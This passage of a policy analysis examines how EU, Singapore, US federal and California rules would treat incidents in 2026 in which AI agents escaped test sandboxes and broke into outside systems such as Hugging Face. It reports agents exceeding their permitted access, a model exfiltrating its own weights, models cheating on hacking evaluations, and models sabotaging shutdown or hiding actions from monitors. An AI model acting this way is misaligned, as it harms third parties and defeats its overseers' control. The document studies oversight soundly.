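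Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

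OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but LawAI shows that the duty to do so depends on a series of interpretations. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it for models. Only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

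The European Commission has filled the gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers these breaches and allows five days for a first report. One of the guidelines' examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, from which LawAI infers that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. Meta, whose model also hacked an outside organisation, declined to sign the code when the Commission released it in 2025, so its position depends more on the act's own wording.

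Another difficulty is that the act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI develops its models for commercial use, so the research exclusion is a poor fit, even for a prototype it never planned to release. The testing exclusion fits that prototype much better. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses this phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, which probably does not include a test that escapes from its sandbox by accident.

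The result changes because some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face, so work with Sol could no longer be described as testing before release. The duty to report also arises when a model contributes only indirectly to an incident. LawAI concludes that once Sol brought the breach within the act, OpenAI's report had to cover the prototype too, because the prototype was the main attacker and a report that omitted it would hardly contain the relevant information. Some scholars go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the rules cannot be enforced until its release.

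If OpenAI had run the same test with only the prototype, it would have had a much better argument for not reporting. Anthropic could make that argument about the unreleased research model that entered an unrelated company's systems. The AI Security Institute puts no models on the market, so these duties do not apply to it.

OpenAI's record suggests that the uncertainty matters in practice. According to LawAI, in May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, so a company that did not report an incident in May or June faced little immediate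 risk.

Since the same date, providers have had to design AI systems so that people who deal directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This could require changes to many of the commercial agents that do not disclose by default that they are AI.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which gives guidance to organisations that build or buy AI agents. The framework is voluntary and creates no penalties or duty to report incidents, but existing law still applies to whoever deploys an agent.

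The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life and help users act responsibly. Within an organisation, senior decision-makers set the agent's permitted goals and overall rules, product teams design and test it, security staff set minimum protections, and users follow the rules. When outside companies supply the model, the agent or its tools, the framework advises the organisation to settle each party's obligations in a contract, but holds the organisation accountable for its own agents.

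This division of work relates more closely to what went wrong in 2026 than anything in SB 53 does. A contract that required either Anthropic or Irregular to check that their test network was sealed might have prevented three break-ins. The framework also recommends running agents in closed environments with limited network access when they do risky work such as executing code, and planning how to take a malfunctioning agent offline. OpenAI believed it was already following the first recommendation, so a company can agree with the whole framework and still have a breach.

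### The Kill Switch Act and the White House commitments

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach in support. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report any loss of control, any model that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitoring, and any event involving at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

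These triggers are much lower than California's, and losing control of 700 agents would seem to meet the last of them. But the duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). ExploitGym was structured testing, though a prosecutor or regulator could argue that the test effectively ended when the agents left the sandbox. A developer could just as easily reply that every agent was still working on its assigned task. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer could treat almost any escape during an evaluation as exempt. SB 53's exception is narrower and covers only deception that a test was meant to provoke.

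The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they did not write the exception with this breach in mind. They could fix the bill by exempting only events that stay inside the test environment. The shutdown power would have helped little in July, because Hugging Face had locked the agents out a week before anyone knew whose they were.

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards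 for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

An auditor would not have had to tell the government about the breach, but could have examined how OpenAI handled the June alert, which METR's review excluded. The value of the promise depends on what each auditor may see, whether it may publish, and what happens to a company that ignores its findings. A company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment, but not from the audits in Illinois.

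### Whether companies should have to report more

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These changes would cover the attack on Hugging Face. They would probably not cover the German wiki, which anyone could edit, or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software store in June, which was the clearest warning of what followed.

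Newsom ordered a broader review on 18 September. He asked officials how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Their recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training and after release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

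The effect of a broader reporting duty in 2026 would have depended on its deadline. LawAI proposes that developers report any case in which a model gets around their controls, whether or not it does harm. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents had done this. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the attack, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation, so even a prompt report might have gone unread. LawAI also proposes letting the office compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved.

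A reporting duty could overwhelm regulators if it covered every attempt by an agent to cheat in a test. The DeepLearning.AI article cites a study by the AI Security Institute in which five leading models tried to cheat in 8 to 14 per cent of hacking evaluations. If that rate held for the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, such a duty would have produced between 11,000 and 20,000 reports. A duty to report each entry into an outsider's system would have produced six, or three if Anthropic grouped the runs by incident.

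The objection is therefore a good reason to choose carefully what triggers a report, but not to keep California's threshold. Developers could give prompt notice when an agent enters an outside system without permission or gains administrator control of the developer's own network, and count lesser attempts in a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest aggregated reports for routine findings and a brief first notice when a full report would distract staff from stopping an attack. LawAI's proposal to add near misses is harder to limit, though it would let developers judge which ones matter.

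Reports can also expose security details. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that other companies use, and publishing the method before the flaw was fixed would have helped criminals. SB 53 already reduces much of this risk by keeping reports confidential and publishing only anonymous totals once a year, starting in 2027. Too much secrecy may be the greater problem. LawAI notes that the state may not pass a report to other developers exposed to the same failure. Irregular's open network connection affected several companies, and the AI Security Institute began its own tests while Anthropic was still investigating. A confidential alert to every organisation running such tests would have been more useful than an annual total.

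The strongest objection is the one about candour. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search its records, and a company that expects a fine or a lawsuit may search less thoroughly. SB 53 makes this worse because its 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident. Its requirement to send the state summaries of internal risk assessments has the same weakness, since a company can reduce what it must send by assessing less. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable methods of detecting incidents, which would make it illegal not to look for them.

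Protecting honest reports would also help. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. American aviation goes further by usually sparing pilots a penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule if they report it within ten days. The reports are confidential and go to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeat accidents and discovering new risks among the uses of incident reports, and neither use requires punishing the person who reports.

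Aviation's reporting scheme works partly because thousands of pilots file reports and no single pilot stands out. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity for long. A promise not to fine a company for what it reports promptly would therefore be more useful than anonymity. The promise should not cover a company's decision to continue a test after a serious alert, or prevent an organisation like Hugging Face from using the facts to claim compensation.

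*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. That is a reasonable plan for such a fast-changing technology. But under the current definition, the state could have received no mandatory reports about agents breaking into other people's computers during the summer of 2026.
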